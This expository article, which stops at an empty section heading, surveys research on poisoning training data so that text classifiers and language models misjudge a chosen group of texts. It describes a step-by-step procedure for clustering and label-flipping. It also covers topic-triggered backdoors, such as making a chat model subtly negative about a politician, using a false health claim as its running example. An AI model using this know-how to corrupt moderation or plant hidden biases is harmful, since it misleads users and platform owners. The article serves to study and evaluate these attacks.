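# Data poisoning that makes text classifiers misjudge a group of similar texts

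## How text classifiers learn and how their training data can be corrupted

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into fixed categories, such as spam and legitimate mail, or true and false claims. Most classifiers learn from examples that people have already sorted, and anyone who can slip bad examples into the collection can change what the program learns. Security researchers call this data poisoning. Some poisoning attacks target a group of related texts, such as every comment on one subject or every wording of one claim. If the attack succeeds, the classifier gets that group wrong but works normally on everything else, so its owner has little reason to look for a fault. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) introduced these as subpopulation attacks, the name research papers now use.

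### Text classifiers

The simplest classifier is a hand-written rule, such as one that marks a review as positive if it contains "love", unless "don't" comes just before it. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) point out in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* that such rules break easily as language and circumstances change. Developers therefore commonly use supervised learning. They collect texts, attach the correct category (the label) to each, and run an algorithm that looks for features that go with each label.

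Early spam filters learned by counting words. SpamBayes, an open-source filter, gives every word a score. If the training set has S spam messages and H legitimate ones, and a word occurs in s of the spam messages and h of the legitimate ones, its score is (s/S) ÷ (s/S + h/H). Suppose there are 1,000 messages of each kind and "tender" occurs in 2 spam messages and 18 legitimate ones. Its score is 0.10, so the word counts as evidence that a message is legitimate. The filter moves the scores of rare words toward 0.5, then combines the scores furthest from 0.5 in a message into one number between 0 and 1. By default, it marks messages above 0.9 as spam, those up to 0.15 as legitimate and the rest as unsure.

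Logistic regression replaces the counts with learned weights. It describes a text by a list of numbers called features, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the products and a constant. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) then turns the sum z into a probability. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a film review with six features, shown here with their weights in parentheses: three positive words (2.5), two negative words (−5.0), one "no" (−1.2), three first- or second-person pronouns (0.5), no exclamation mark (2.0), and the natural logarithm of the review's length, ln(66) = 4.19 (0.7). With a constant of 0.1, z is 0.833, so the probability that the review is positive is σ(0.833) ≈ 0.70.

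Training sets the weights. The algorithm measures the loss, a number that grows as the classifier gives the recorded label a lower probability, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this many times. In logistic regression the loss on one example is −ln p, where p is the probability of the recorded label. If the review above is recorded as positive, the loss is 0.36 and the next step raises the weight on positive words. If somebody has recorded the same review as negative, the loss is 1.20 and the step lowers that weight by more than twice as much as the other step would have raised it. The calculation uses nothing about the review except those six numbers and the recorded label.

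Newer classifiers start from a language model already trained on a large body of text. The most common one in this literature is BERT, which Google released in 2018. Jurafsky and Martin describe its training as masking a word in a passage and having the model guess it from the words on both sides. A developer then adds a small classification layer and continues the training on labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning. Jagielski and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on 12,500 IMDB film reviews, in four passes through the data. The model had about 110 million adjustable numbers, and the added layer had 1,538. That layer is essentially logistic regression again, using features from the earlier training instead of six that a person chose.

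A large language model can also classify text without labelled examples, by being asked which category a text belongs to. *Large Language Models For Text Classification* (2025) reports that GPT-4 and Llama 3 beat older methods at sorting job reviews into several categories by where the employees worked, but took longer to answer. For deciding whether a news article was fake, a two-way choice, simpler models gave a better balance of accuracy and speed. Both language models are now old, so the accuracy comparison has probably shifted in favour of prompting. Speed still matters to a service that has to judge every post as it arrives. Because a prompted model has no labelled training set, an attacker would have to corrupt the data used to train the language model itself.

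### Embeddings

The features that a model like BERT computes for a text form the text's embedding, a list of numbers (768 for the standard BERT) that represents the text. If these numbers are treated as coordinates, each text is a point in a space, and texts that the model treats alike lie close together.

Related meanings end up close together because words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar surroundings, as linguists observed in the 1950s. In the Wikipedia counts that Jurafsky and Martin print, for example, "cherry" occurs near "pie" 442 times, near "data" 8 times and near "computer" twice. For "strawberry" the counts are 60, 0 and 0, and for "digital" they are 5, 1,683 and 1,670. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists, a·b / (|a| |b|), which for counts runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same proportions). On these three counts, "cherry"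 and "strawberry" have a cosine of almost exactly 1, while "cherry" and "digital" have a cosine of 0.02. Current models learn their lists by prediction instead of counting neighbours, and they produce lists for sentences and whole documents, but the same principle applies.

A classifier that uses embeddings can handle words that never occurred in its training set. If it is trained on negative reviews containing "awful", it also learns something about "dreadful", because the embeddings of the two words lie close together. A filter that counts words would learn nothing about "dreadful" from "awful". Poisoning a group of similar texts exploits this generalization, since a few incorrect training examples may affect how the model classifies many texts it has never seen.

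Texts used in similar ways tend to have similar embeddings, even when one is true and the other false. A claim and its denial share most of their words and appear in the same discussions, so their embeddings can be close together, which can make it harder for a classifier to tell true claims from false ones.

### Where the training examples come from

Large training sets have many suppliers, and what an attacker can alter depends on which of them the attacker is or can impersonate.

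Much training text comes from scraping the web. OpenAI trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on web pages whose links at least three users of the forum site Reddit had interacted with. Jagielski and colleagues note that someone with a handful of Reddit accounts could easily have added pages to the collection. Whoever writes a scraped post controls its wording, and sometimes its label too. In the IMDB collection of film reviews, for example, the label comes from the score the reviewer gave the film. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also lists open datasets and outside data vendors as entry points for poisoned data.

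User reports are a second source of training data, and their abuse is the best documented. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), which draws on experience with Google's anti-abuse defences, describes spammer groups that reported huge numbers of their own messages as "not spam" to shift Gmail's filter. At least four large-scale attempts took place between late November 2017 and early 2018. People also do the reverse, flagging a competitor's legitimate content as abusive. In both cases the attacker changes labels, on a scale that depends on how many accounts they control.

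Paid raters also supply labels, for texts that other people have picked. A dishonest rater could mislabel every text on one subject, and a dishonest contractor could do so across a whole team. If another model assigns the labels, an attacker doesn't need a dishonest rater and only has to find texts that the model mislabels and post them where the scraper will collect them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a similar situation in malware detection, where attackers can submit files to shared databases and antivirus software assigns the labels.

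Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world because it requires some control over training. The cases they list all involve systems that kept learning from new data after release. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay off Twitter in 2016 after less than 24 hours, and the Gmail campaigns relied on a filter that Google updated continuously. The third case is the closest to an attack on a group of similar texts. Somebody submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform, and the detection service VirusTotal came to misclassify that family. The attack targeted variants of a program, much as an attack on a text classifier might target variants of a false claim.

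### Poisoning, evasion and what attackers want

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the model makes errors the attacker wants. A developer with a clean training set D looks for the model f with the lowest loss ℓ(D, f). If an attacker adds a set of examples P, the developer unknowingly minimises ℓ(D ∪ P, f) instead. The attacker can give unaltered texts the wrong labels (label flipping) or choose texts that cause the errors even though a human checker would accept their labels (clean-label poisoning).

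Evasion changes the input after training and leaves the model as it is. Bursztein describes a spammer who noticed that if an email had several attachments of the same kind, Gmail displayed only the last. The spammer added an invisible first part to each message and filled it with the names of reputable websites. Because the filter did not change, every new message needed the trick. A poisoner instead tampers with the training data, and the trained model can then misclassify ordinary texts by people who have never heard of the attack.

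Researchers usually sort poisoning by its aim, and there are three classic ones.

Availability poisoning tries to make a classifier useless by lowering its overall accuracy. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) did this to SpamBayes with spam that contained an entire dictionary, so that ordinary words acquired high spam scores. Adding 101 such emails to a training set of 10,000 made the filter not worth using. The attack is conspicuous because the owner can see accuracy collapse and because the emails are enormous. In one version, they made up 2% of the messages but contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail.

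Targeted poisoning tries to make a classifier misclassify one or a few chosen inputs. It barely changes overall accuracy, which makes the attack harder to notice. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) argues that the high average success rates in earlier papers hide how much harder some inputs are to attack than others.

Backdoor poisoning trains a model to misclassify inputs that contain a trigger, a signal chosen by the attacker, and to behave normally otherwise. The first well-known example used a small patch on images, and researchers have since built hidden backdoors into models that detect toxic comments. The attacker has to put the trigger in both the training data and the later input.

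A group attack falls between availability and targeted poisoning. Jagielski and colleagues describe the attacker's choice of target with a filter function, a rule that determines whether an input belongs to the target. The attack is targeted if the rule selects a single text and an availability attack if it selects every text. Unlike a backdoor, a group attack doesn't need a trigger in the victims' texts.

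The spam work had already pointed to that middle ground. Besides the dictionary attack, Nelson and colleagues tried a "focused" attack, in which, for example, a contractor keeps rival bids out of a customer's inbox by sending the customer spam full of the rivals' names and products. In the SpamBayes example above, forty extra spam messages containing "tender" would raise that word's score from 0.10 to 0.69. These messages really are spam, so their labels are correct. Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on a 5,000-message inbox, targeting 20 individual emails separately. With 300 attack emails, they changed the filter's verdict on 60% of the targets even when the attacker could guess only 30% of the words. They note that bids may well share a template, in which case the attack would presumably catch all of them, but they did not measure this. Jagielski and colleagues did, by scoring their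 attacks on members of the group that were in neither the training set nor the attacker's own data.

### The attacker's assumed powers

How alarming a poisoning result is depends heavily on what the experimenters let the attacker do. Most later discussion of group attacks starts from the limits that Jagielski and colleagues set. Their attacker can add only a few examples to the training set and cannot change or remove existing ones. The attacker never sees the model's parameters or the actual training data, and cannot edit the inputs that the finished model receives.

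The attacker does have enough computing power to train a comparable model and a separate collection of similar data. The attacker also knows the loss function and, in most of the experiments, the model's architecture. Vassilev and colleagues would call this a gray-box setting, partway between an attacker who knows nothing and one who knows everything. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows the training data, the architecture and the model's parameters at every step of training. This is unrealistic but sensible for a paper about guarantees, since a guarantee that holds against such an attacker also holds against weaker ones.

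The assumption that the attacker has similar data looks the most generous to the attacker. In their film-review experiments, Jagielski and colleagues split IMDB's 25,000 training reviews in half and gave one half to the developer and the other to the attacker, so the two sets were as similar as possible. They defend this by pointing to the many public datasets, which is fair for film reviews. But someone attacking a platform's moderation system could collect the same public posts and still have to guess how the platform's raters label borderline ones, and would probably do somewhat worse.

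The basic attack also lets the attacker choose the labels on the added examples. Someone who floods a service with false reports has roughly that power, and so does a reviewer whose score serves as the label. If paid raters label the posts, an attacker who only writes them has to use clean-label methods, which work with correctly labeled examples, or write texts that the raters will mislabel.

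## What counts as a group of similar texts

An attacker who wants a classifier to misjudge a group of texts must first define which texts belong to it. Jagielski and colleagues represent this definition as a filter function F, which returns 1 for texts in the group and 0 for all others. F has to work on texts that nobody has written yet, since those are the ones the attacker cares about.

Suppose a platform trains a classifier on 50,000 posts that raters have labelled as misleading or acceptable. Of these posts, 500 are versions of the false claim that garlic cures measles, all labelled "misleading". Someone who wants the claim to circulate would choose a filter function that returns 1 for any post making the claim, in whatever words, and 0 for everything else.

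### Target damage and collateral damage

Let f be the classifier that the platform gets from clean data, and f_P the one it gets from the same data plus the poisoned examples P. Jagielski and colleagues score an attack with two differences in error rate:

target damage = Pr[f_P(x) ≠ y | F(x) = 1] − Pr[f(x) ≠ y | F(x) = 1]

collateral damage = Pr[f_P(x) ≠ y | F(x) = 0] − Pr[f(x) ≠ y | F(x) = 0]

Here x is a random text of the kind the classifier will be used on, y is its correct label, and the vertical bar means "given that". If the clean classifier judges 95 of 100 new garlic posts correctly and the poisoned one only 35, target damage is 60 percentage points. Collateral damage is the same drop in accuracy, measured on all other posts. The attacker wants high target damage and collateral damage close to zero, using few poisoned examples.

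Because of the subtraction, mistakes the classifier would have made anyway don't count. Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, used a cruder measure on artificial data points and on a table of people's incomes and demographic details. They counted an attack as successful once the classifier gave the attacker's label to at least half of the group, and they excluded groups that reached that level without poison. They first required the whole group to get that label, but then a few unusual members determined how hard the attack looked.

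Both damages are defined on unseen texts, which rules out some attacks that look similar. An earlier attack on image classifiers, for instance, targeted a hand-picked set of green cars, but its designers never tried it on other green cars. Their test can't show whether the classifier learned something wrong about green cars in general or only about those pictures. In the garlic example, an attacker would gain very little from a classifier that accepted only the 500 posts the raters had already seen.

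### Why overall accuracy hides the attack

If the group makes up a share s of the test data, the loss in overall accuracy is

overall loss = s × target damage + (1 − s) × collateral damage

Suppose garlic posts are 1% of the test data, as they are of the training data. With 60 points of target damage and no collateral damage, overall accuracy falls by 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 points, say from 95.0% to 94.4%. In a test set of 5,000 posts, that is 30 errors beyond the usual 250. If the platform scores each new version of its classifier on a fresh sample of that size, two equally good versions typically differ by about 0.4 points through luck alone, so a drop of 0.6 points is unlikely to prompt an investigation.

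Collateral damage enters the sum with a weight of 0.99, so half a point of it would lower overall accuracy almost as much as the entire loss on garlic posts. In their film-review experiments, Jagielski and colleagues fine-tuned all of BERT after adding one poisoned review for every clean one in the target group, and the five worst-hit groups lost 12.9 points on average. Each group was about 1% of the data, so this lowered overall accuracy by only 0.13 points. Accuracy outside the groups fell by an average of 0.53 points, so about four fifths of the overall loss came from reviews the attacker was not targeting. When they fine-tuned only BERT's last layers, accuracy outside the groups rose by 0.29 points, and the poisoned classifiers scored slightly better overall than the clean one. Changes this small are probably noise from retraining, so an owner tracking overall accuracy would mostly be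 measuring that noise.

*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) reports a more extreme case with sound recordings. The dataset had about 9,600 clips of vehicles at Melbourne intersections in six categories, and 2.7% of the clips were of trucks. Dahme changed the labels of 48 truck clips to "car". Across three training runs, the resulting network classified 95.7% of unseen trucks as cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

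Dahme concludes that an attack on a rare category can never lower overall accuracy by more than the category's share of the data, whatever the model. This is the formula above with collateral damage set to zero, so it holds only if the poison does not harm accuracy on the other categories. By the formula, misclassifying nearly all of the trucks should have lowered overall accuracy by up to 2.6 points, but overall accuracy held steady. Either the clean network was already mistaking many trucks for something other than cars, or accuracy on the other vehicles rose. Dahme reports only that the clean network classified almost no trucks as cars. The counts may also be unreliable, since the largest attack relabels 192 trucks and the training set held only about 182. The basic result is plausible, but it comes from one small network and a tiny category.

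Trucks were a separate category, so an owner who checked accuracy by category would have noticed the drop. Garlic posts are mixed in with other misleading posts. If 10,000 of the 50,000 posts are misleading, a 60-point drop in accuracy on garlic posts lowers accuracy on misleading posts by only 3 points. To see the full drop, the platform would have to score garlic posts separately, and it has no reason to do that unless it already suspects a problem with them.

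### Two ways to draw the group

A filter function can use annotations, which are descriptions that people attach to the examples in addition to the label. Jagielski and colleagues call this FeatureMatch. The function returns 1 if an example's annotations exactly match the ones the attacker picked, such as a topic or a kind of person the text mentions.

In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) define groups by combining yes-or-no annotations, so m annotations divide the data into 2^m non-overlapping groups. Their text data is CivilComments, a collection of internet comments for training classifiers to recognise toxic language. One group consists of the 314 comments annotated both "nontoxic" and "buddhist". Every comment in a group should get the same label, because the correct label is part of the group's definition. Target damage to this group therefore means that the classifier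 labels harmless comments mentioning Buddhists as toxic.

The alternative, ClusterMatch, needs no annotations, and nobody has to say what the texts in a group have in common. The attacker trains a classifier on their own data, computes an embedding for each text and compresses it to a shorter list of numbers. The k-means algorithm then places a chosen number of centres among the texts so that each text lies close to one of them. The filter function returns 1 for any text, old or new, whose nearest centre is the one the attacker has chosen.

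The attacker chooses the number of clusters. Jagielski and colleagues tried 50, 100, 200 and 400 and found little difference. If there are too few, each cluster is so big that the damage can show in overall accuracy. With 400, some clusters had no members in the test set, so the attack's effect on them couldn't be measured. They settled on 100. That would divide the platform's 50,000 posts into clusters of 500 on average, the same size as the garlic group, but the garlic posts wouldn't necessarily make up one of them.

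Annotation and clustering give the same group only if the model's embeddings separate texts by the annotated property. Jagielski and colleagues looked at clusters from a model trained to tell men from women in photographs of faces. One contained mostly older white men. Another mixed bearded men and men with darker skin, possibly with some white men in dim light. People would recognise the first as a group, and an attacker might want to target it. The second seems to depend partly on how the photographs were taken. Text clusters presumably also reflect incidental features, such as length or writing style.

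Attackers usually begin with a subject. Someone promoting garlic as a cure, for example, would gain nothing from poisoning a cluster of long, badly punctuated posts, however easy that is. Attacks on clusters tend to be stronger, but Gupta and colleagues define groups by annotations because these are closer to what a real attacker would target.

Jagielski and colleagues also give a general definition meant to cover both methods: a group is a set of inputs that are close to each other under some measure of distance. For annotations, the distance is 0 between members of the same group and 1 between members of different groups. If such a distance is allowed, any set of texts qualifies, including all posts whose length in characters is a multiple of 100. A filter function can pick out these posts exactly, and they make up roughly 1% of all posts. Yet a text classifier would have great difficulty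 treating them differently from posts one character longer, so an attack would either fail or cause collateral damage by changing how the classifier treats other posts. In practice, a set of texts is therefore a usable target only so far as the classifier can learn to tell it apart from other texts, a limit the definition doesn't include.

### Hard cases

Paraphrases of one claim are hard to separate from other texts, even though they look like the clearest example of a group. "Garlic cures measles" and "my aunt skipped the doctor and used cloves, spots gone in a week" make the same claim in different words. "Garlic does not cure measles" denies that claim but shares most of its words with the first post, so its embedding may well be closer to the first post's than the second post's is. A cluster around the claim would therefore probably include posts that deny it.

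The definition of the group changes the measured damage. Suppose a cluster contains all 500 posts making a claim and 100 acceptable posts denying it, and the poisoned classifier now wrongly accepts 300 of the 500. Target damage is 60 percentage points over the posts that make the claim but 50 over the whole cluster, because the classifier still handles the denials correctly. The attack and the harm are the same in both cases, so a target damage figure means little without the filter function that defines the group.

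Comments that name a religion are much easier to pick out, because a list of words is nearly enough. Gupta and colleagues note that the CivilComments groups depend on a small set of specific words. But hateful and harmless comments use the same names. An attacker who wants to silence a religious community would push the whole group toward "toxic". The hateful comments were already toxic, so all of the damage would fall on the harmless ones. Averaging the attack's effect over every comment that names the religion would therefore understate the harm to its members.

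A language detector can serve as the filter function for texts in one language, but those texts may have nothing else in common. They cover every subject and every label. A model that has learned to represent translations similarly may also place a German post about garlic closer to its English translation than to a German post about football.

In *BadLingual*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) poisoned Llama 3.1, a large language model, by translating some of the training questions from a commonsense quiz into a chosen language and replacing the answers with one they had picked. With German, the model then gave the planted answer to 98% of German questions from the same quiz. On five other sets of German questions, the rate ranged from 5% to 70%. They had wanted the attack to affect German speakers in general, but the model had learned something narrower, closer to "German questions of this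 sort". Testing only on unseen questions from the same quiz would have made the attack look almost perfect, so the unseen texts used for testing need to come from the whole group, including the parts that the poison didn't resemble.

The last case is a single target text together with its near neighbours. An attacker could define the group as every post whose embedding lies within some distance of one particular garlic post. As that distance shrinks to zero, the attack becomes ordinary targeted poisoning of a single input, with no natural cutoff between the two. Researchers can check whether the attacker tuned the poison to known neighbours or whether new texts inside the boundary are misjudged as well. Rose and colleagues define each group as a fixed set of data points. They admit that their attacks are therefore technically targeted attacks on a set of points, but keep the group framing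 because the attacks don't aim at any point in particular.

### When the trigger is a topic or a language

The trigger of a backdoor is usually something added to the input, such as an odd word. Some newer backdoors use a topic as the trigger, and these are hard to distinguish from attacks on a group of similar texts.

The best-known example is Virtual Prompt Injection, which Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) tested in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* on Alpaca, a chat model trained on 52,000 pairs of requests and answers. They replaced 52 of those pairs with requests about Joe Biden and answers written to be subtly negative about him. The share of negative answers to questions about Biden rose from 0% to 40%. The model responds as if it had been instructed to criticise Biden, although users never see or type such an instruction.

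Yan and colleagues define their "trigger scenario" as a set of requests with something in common, such as discussing Joe Biden. A rule that decides which requests belong to that set is a filter function. Roughly as Jagielski and colleagues would have done, they tested new questions on the chosen topic, limiting how much the wording could overlap with the poisoned requests, and similar questions about other topics to check for spillover. In another experiment, they designed the poison to add a useless line to Python programs. The line appeared in 39.6% of answers to Python problems and 3.0% of answers to Java problems, so the effect spread slightly to a closely related group.

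The main difference is that a classifier's verdict on a post is right or wrong, so errors can be counted, while an unflattering answer about a politician has no correct label to compare it with. Yan and colleagues therefore had another language model rate each answer as positive, neutral or negative. They acknowledge in a footnote that their attack is, strictly speaking, targeted poisoning, and that they use "backdoor" loosely.

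Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, use the same kind of topic trigger but make the model's builder the attacker. The builder can poison as much of the training data as they like, since they have nobody to hide it from. On a scale of negativity from 0 to 1, the clean version of Llama 2 averaged 0.13 when asked about abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI. Virtual Prompt Injection, which is triggered by topic, raised this to 0.37. Two methods triggered by particular words, such as "lorry" or "btw", reached 0.21 and 0.22. Two other topic-triggered methods reached 0.21 and 0.29, so a topic isn't automatically a better trigger. Most of the altered models scored within 0.05 of the clean one on a general-knowledge test, so a buyer who relied on such a test would notice little wrong. Wang and colleagues likewise imagine a malicious provider who publishes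 the finished model. In both cases the effect on victims is very similar to that of a group attack, but the developer is the attacker, so checking the training data for outside tampering wouldn't help.

A practical way to separate the two families is to ask whether anyone has to alter the input. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "identity trigger" for cases where the input stays exactly as its writer left it. It also describes attackers who choose what to poison by meaning, for example all texts about political issues. An attack that combines these two choices is a group attack. By this test, Virtual Prompt Injection and BadLingual are group attacks on chat models, whatever their inventors call them.

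Researchers don't agree on names for these attacks, so a name doesn't show whether an attack targets a group of similar texts. Das and colleagues call them semantically triggered backdoors, while *Lethe* (2025) calls the same attacks "triggerless". Wang and colleagues, in a table comparing their method with earlier ones, list Virtual Prompt Injection as an attack triggered by a specific word.

Group attacks can't always be told apart from backdoor attacks by asking whether someone has to edit a text to get it misjudged. Suppose an attacker has taught a moderation classifier to accept any comment that names a certain religion. Abusive comments that name the religion then get through unedited, which makes this a group attack. But someone who knows about the weakness can also add the name to an abusive comment on another subject to get it through, using the name as a backdoor trigger.

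An attack meant to work only when a trigger is present can also affect a whole class. Besides changing labels, Dahme tried a backdoor on the vehicle sounds, stamping a small white square as the trigger on the spectrogram (an image of the sound) of each poisoned truck clip. After training, the network misclassified 94.87% of trucks with the square as cars, and the same share of trucks without it. Dahme's explanation is that the 48 poisoned clips were about a quarter of the trucks in the training set, which left too few clean ones for the network to learn what a truck sounds like.

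## How the attack is carried out

In the basic version of the attack, the attacker takes ordinary texts from the target group, gives them the wrong label and gets them into the training set. The attacker doesn't need to write any texts specially. Jagielski and colleagues published the standard procedure, in which most of the effort goes into finding a group of texts that the classifier will treat alike.

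### The procedure

The attacker first trains a stand-in classifier that does the same job as the developer's but learns from the attacker's own data. In the film-review experiment, the stand-in is a BERT model trained on the attacker's half of the IMDB reviews. The attacker can't see the real classifier's embeddings, so they use the stand-in's.

The attacker then clusters the embeddings, which can come from any of the neural network's stages of computation, called layers. Jagielski and colleagues compared the options on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The five worst-hit clusters lost an average of 7.3 points of accuracy when the researchers clustered the raw pixels and 12.3 points when they clustered the output of the network's last layer, so they used the last layer from then on. They shortened each embedding to ten numbers with principal component analysis,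 which keeps the directions in which the embeddings differ most.

Next the attacker picks a cluster that serves their purpose and looks easy to poison. The algorithm determines which clusters exist, so there may not be one that fits the garlic posts. That matters less to an attacker with a broader aim, such as disrupting a self-driving car's reading of street signs, who can target whichever signs are most vulnerable.

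Finally, the attacker draws random examples of the chosen cluster from their own data, gives them all the label they want the classifier to learn, and adds them to the training set. For the garlic cure, these would be real posts making the claim, now labelled "acceptable". The wrong labels cause the classifier's errors, and the filter function is supposed to limit those errors to the group. The wording of the posts doesn't reveal the attack, because people wrote them for ordinary reasons, but someone who reads a post together with its label could notice the mismatch.

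### The poisoning ratio

If the training set holds m clean examples of the target group, the attacker adds αm poisoned ones, where α is the poisoning ratio. With 500 garlic posts, the attacker adds 250 poisoned posts at α = 0.5 and 1,000 at α = 2. If the group makes up a share s of the clean data, the poison makes up αs/(1 + αs) of the final training set. For garlic posts (s = 0.01), that is just under 2% at α = 2.

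The ratio is relative to the size of the group, not the whole dataset, because a classifier judges a text largely by the training examples that resemble it. Its judgement of garlic posts depends mostly on the poisoned posts and the 500 correctly labelled ones, and the other 49,500 posts hardly matter. If the target group had 5,000 posts, the same 250 poisoned examples would be the same share of the whole dataset, but α would be only 0.05 and they would probably achieve very little. The attacker doesn't know m and has to estimate it from their own data.

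### The film-review experiment

The best evidence that this works on text comes from IMDB reviews, which the classifier had to sort into positive and negative. The developer and the attacker each had 12,500 training reviews. Jagielski and colleagues divided the reviews into 100 clusters but tested only 30, because each combination of cluster and α requires training BERT again. They picked the ten clusters on which the clean classifier was least confident, ten in the middle and the ten on which it was most confident.

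In the 2021 version of their paper, with every layer of BERT fine-tuned, target damage in the worst cluster was 5 points at α = 0.5, 20 points at α = 1 and 51 points at α = 2. Target damage averaged 30 points across the five worst clusters at α = 2. Fine-tuning only the last layers made the classifier much less vulnerable.

These are the worst of 30 clusters, so an attacker who picks a cluster for its subject should expect a smaller effect. In the paper's 2020 version, the ten clusters on which BERT was most confident lost 14 points on average at α = 2, and the ten on which it was least confident lost 3. The attacker also doesn't know in advance which cluster will be worst, though someone with enough computing power could estimate this by first trying the attack on a stand-in model.

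The 2020 version describes the same design but has rather different results for the worst cluster. The table gives target damage in percentage points.

| Layers of BERT fine-tuned, and version | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All layers, 2021 | 5 | 20 | 51 |
| All layers, 2020 | 21 | 24 | 35 |
| Last layers only, 2020 | 19 | 22 | 24 |

The averages over the five worst clusters agree better. For α = 2 with all layers fine-tuned, they are 30 points in 2021 and 25 in 2020. For α = 1, they are 13 and 15. Those averages seem safer to rely on than the 51.

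At α = 2, the attack on the worst cluster in the 2021 version took an estimated 258 poisoned reviews, or 2% of the training set. This estimate is twice the cluster's average size, which the results table lists as 129. The paper is inconsistent about this column, because its discussion of the income data treats it as a count of poisoned points. But the column's heading and caption describe clusters, and 129 is close to the 125 reviews that an average cluster would hold, so cluster size is the more likely reading. The attacker's half of the data would contain only about 129 reviews from such a cluster, so at α = 2 most of them were presumably added twice.

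### Clusters of claims

Film reviews in the same cluster may have little in common that a reader would recognise. In *Claim-Guided Textual Backdoor Attack for Practical Applications*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2024) clustered the claims that texts make, which is closer to what a propagandist would want. They used language tools to extract short factual statements about named people, places or organisations from each text, computed an embedding for each statement, and grouped similar statements. A text that makes two claims can therefore belong to two clusters.

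One of their datasets contains 10,663 posts about COVID-19, labelled real or fake. They trained a separate BERT model for each target cluster, and these models gave the attacker's label to 88.5% of the unseen posts in the clusters. Accuracy on other posts fell only from 97.0% to 96.3%.

The attacker here also builds the model and uploads it for others to download. Song and colleagues removed the correctly labelled members of the target cluster from the training set, included ten copies of each mislabelled one, and changed the training so that posts making the same claim ended up with similar embeddings. An attacker who can only add examples could do the copying but not the other two steps. The attack still succeeded 82% of the time without the change to the embeddings, so that step was not essential.

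Filtering posts by the claim they make separates the target group from other posts better than filtering by a word. For comparison, they trained BERT with a cruder filter function, which gave the attacker's label to any post containing the most frequent noun in the target cluster. This flipped 95% of the target posts but cut accuracy on other posts to 87%, because many unrelated posts contain the same noun. Requiring the three most frequent nouns together brought accuracy back to 96.5%, but the success rate dropped to 70%.

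### Clusters and annotated groups

On images and tables, Jagielski and colleagues could compare clusters with groups defined by annotations. The images were the photographs of men's and women's faces, grouped by race and age bracket. The table held demographic details for predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with people grouped by education, race and gender. In the 2020 version, at α = 2, the five worst-hit annotated groups of faces lost 19 points on average, and the five worst-hit clusters lost 34. On the income table, the figures were 20 and 37.

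Clusters are probably easier to poison than annotated groups because they follow distinctions the model already makes. But part of the gap comes from the number of groups compared. The face dataset has five race categories and the researchers used four age brackets, so there were at most 20 annotated groups, against 100 clusters. The worst five of 100 will look worse than the worst five of 20 even if both kinds of group are equally vulnerable. Some groups were also tiny. The worst annotated group in the income table lost 31 points at α = 0.5, 47 at α = 1 and 25 at α = 2. The damage fell by almost half when the poison doubled, which suggests that a few test examples decided the result.

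Jagielski and colleagues also tried embeddings from a different model than the one under attack, and concluded that the attack works without knowledge of the developer's model architecture. Their test with CIFAR-10 photographs supports this, because clusters of raw pixels, which require no model, still gave more than half the damage that the best layer gave.

### Computing better poison

Label flipping changes only the labels of examples. An attacker who can also edit the examples themselves can try to compute more harmful ones. An image is a list of pixel brightnesses, so the attacker can calculate how the classifier's errors on the target group would change if each pixel in a poisoned image were slightly brighter or darker. These rates of change, one for each pixel, make up the gradient. The attacker shifts every pixel a little in the direction that increases the errors, recalculates the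 gradient, and repeats.

Jagielski and colleagues tested these attacks on ten groups of faces. When only the model's last layer was trained, label flipping at α = 1 caused 8.4 points of target damage on average, and gradient steps raised that to 15.5. Influence functions, which estimate more exactly how changing a training example affects the finished model, raised it to 38.6 but took 5.4 hours per attack instead of 40 seconds. When every layer was trained, gradient steps did less damage than plain label flipping (18.2 points against 23.5), and influence functions were too slow to finish.

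Choosing targets from one cluster also helps gradient methods designed for other purposes. Witches' Brew, for example, alters training images so that a model misjudges particular target images. With 500 altered images and 30 targets, it fooled the model on 13.4% of the targets when all 30 came from one cluster, and on 7.2% when they were random members of one category.

Text can't be changed in small steps. The attacker can calculate which direction to move a word's embedding, but the resulting point will almost never be the embedding of an actual word, and substituting the nearest real word may change the meaning or make the sentence ungrammatical. For this reason, Jagielski and colleagues ran the gradient experiments on face images and used label flipping for the reviews.

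In *Poison Attacks against Text Datasets with Conditional Adversarially Regularized Autoencoder*, Chan, Tay and colleagues (2020) trained a network to turn restaurant reviews into lists of numbers and back into text, so that they could change the numbers and let the network write the sentence. To target reviews connected with Asian people, they averaged the lists for all reviews containing the word "Asian", added this average to the lists of other positive reviews, and labelled the resulting texts "negative". For example, "He was clever, funny and very engaging" became "This place is good Asian food."

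Poisoning 1% of the training examples was enough to make BERT misjudge most positive texts produced in this way. But five human raters found only 29% of the "Asian" texts natural, compared with 96% of the original reviews. In a second set of texts, built around the word "waitress", 61% were rated natural, perhaps because more of the original reviews contained that word. Chan and colleagues measured success on texts that the same network had rewritten, which makes this a backdoor with a topic as its trigger. They didn't report how the poisoned classifier handled ordinary reviews of Asian restaurants, so the target damage, as defined for group attacks, is unknown.

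### Poisoned texts with correct labels

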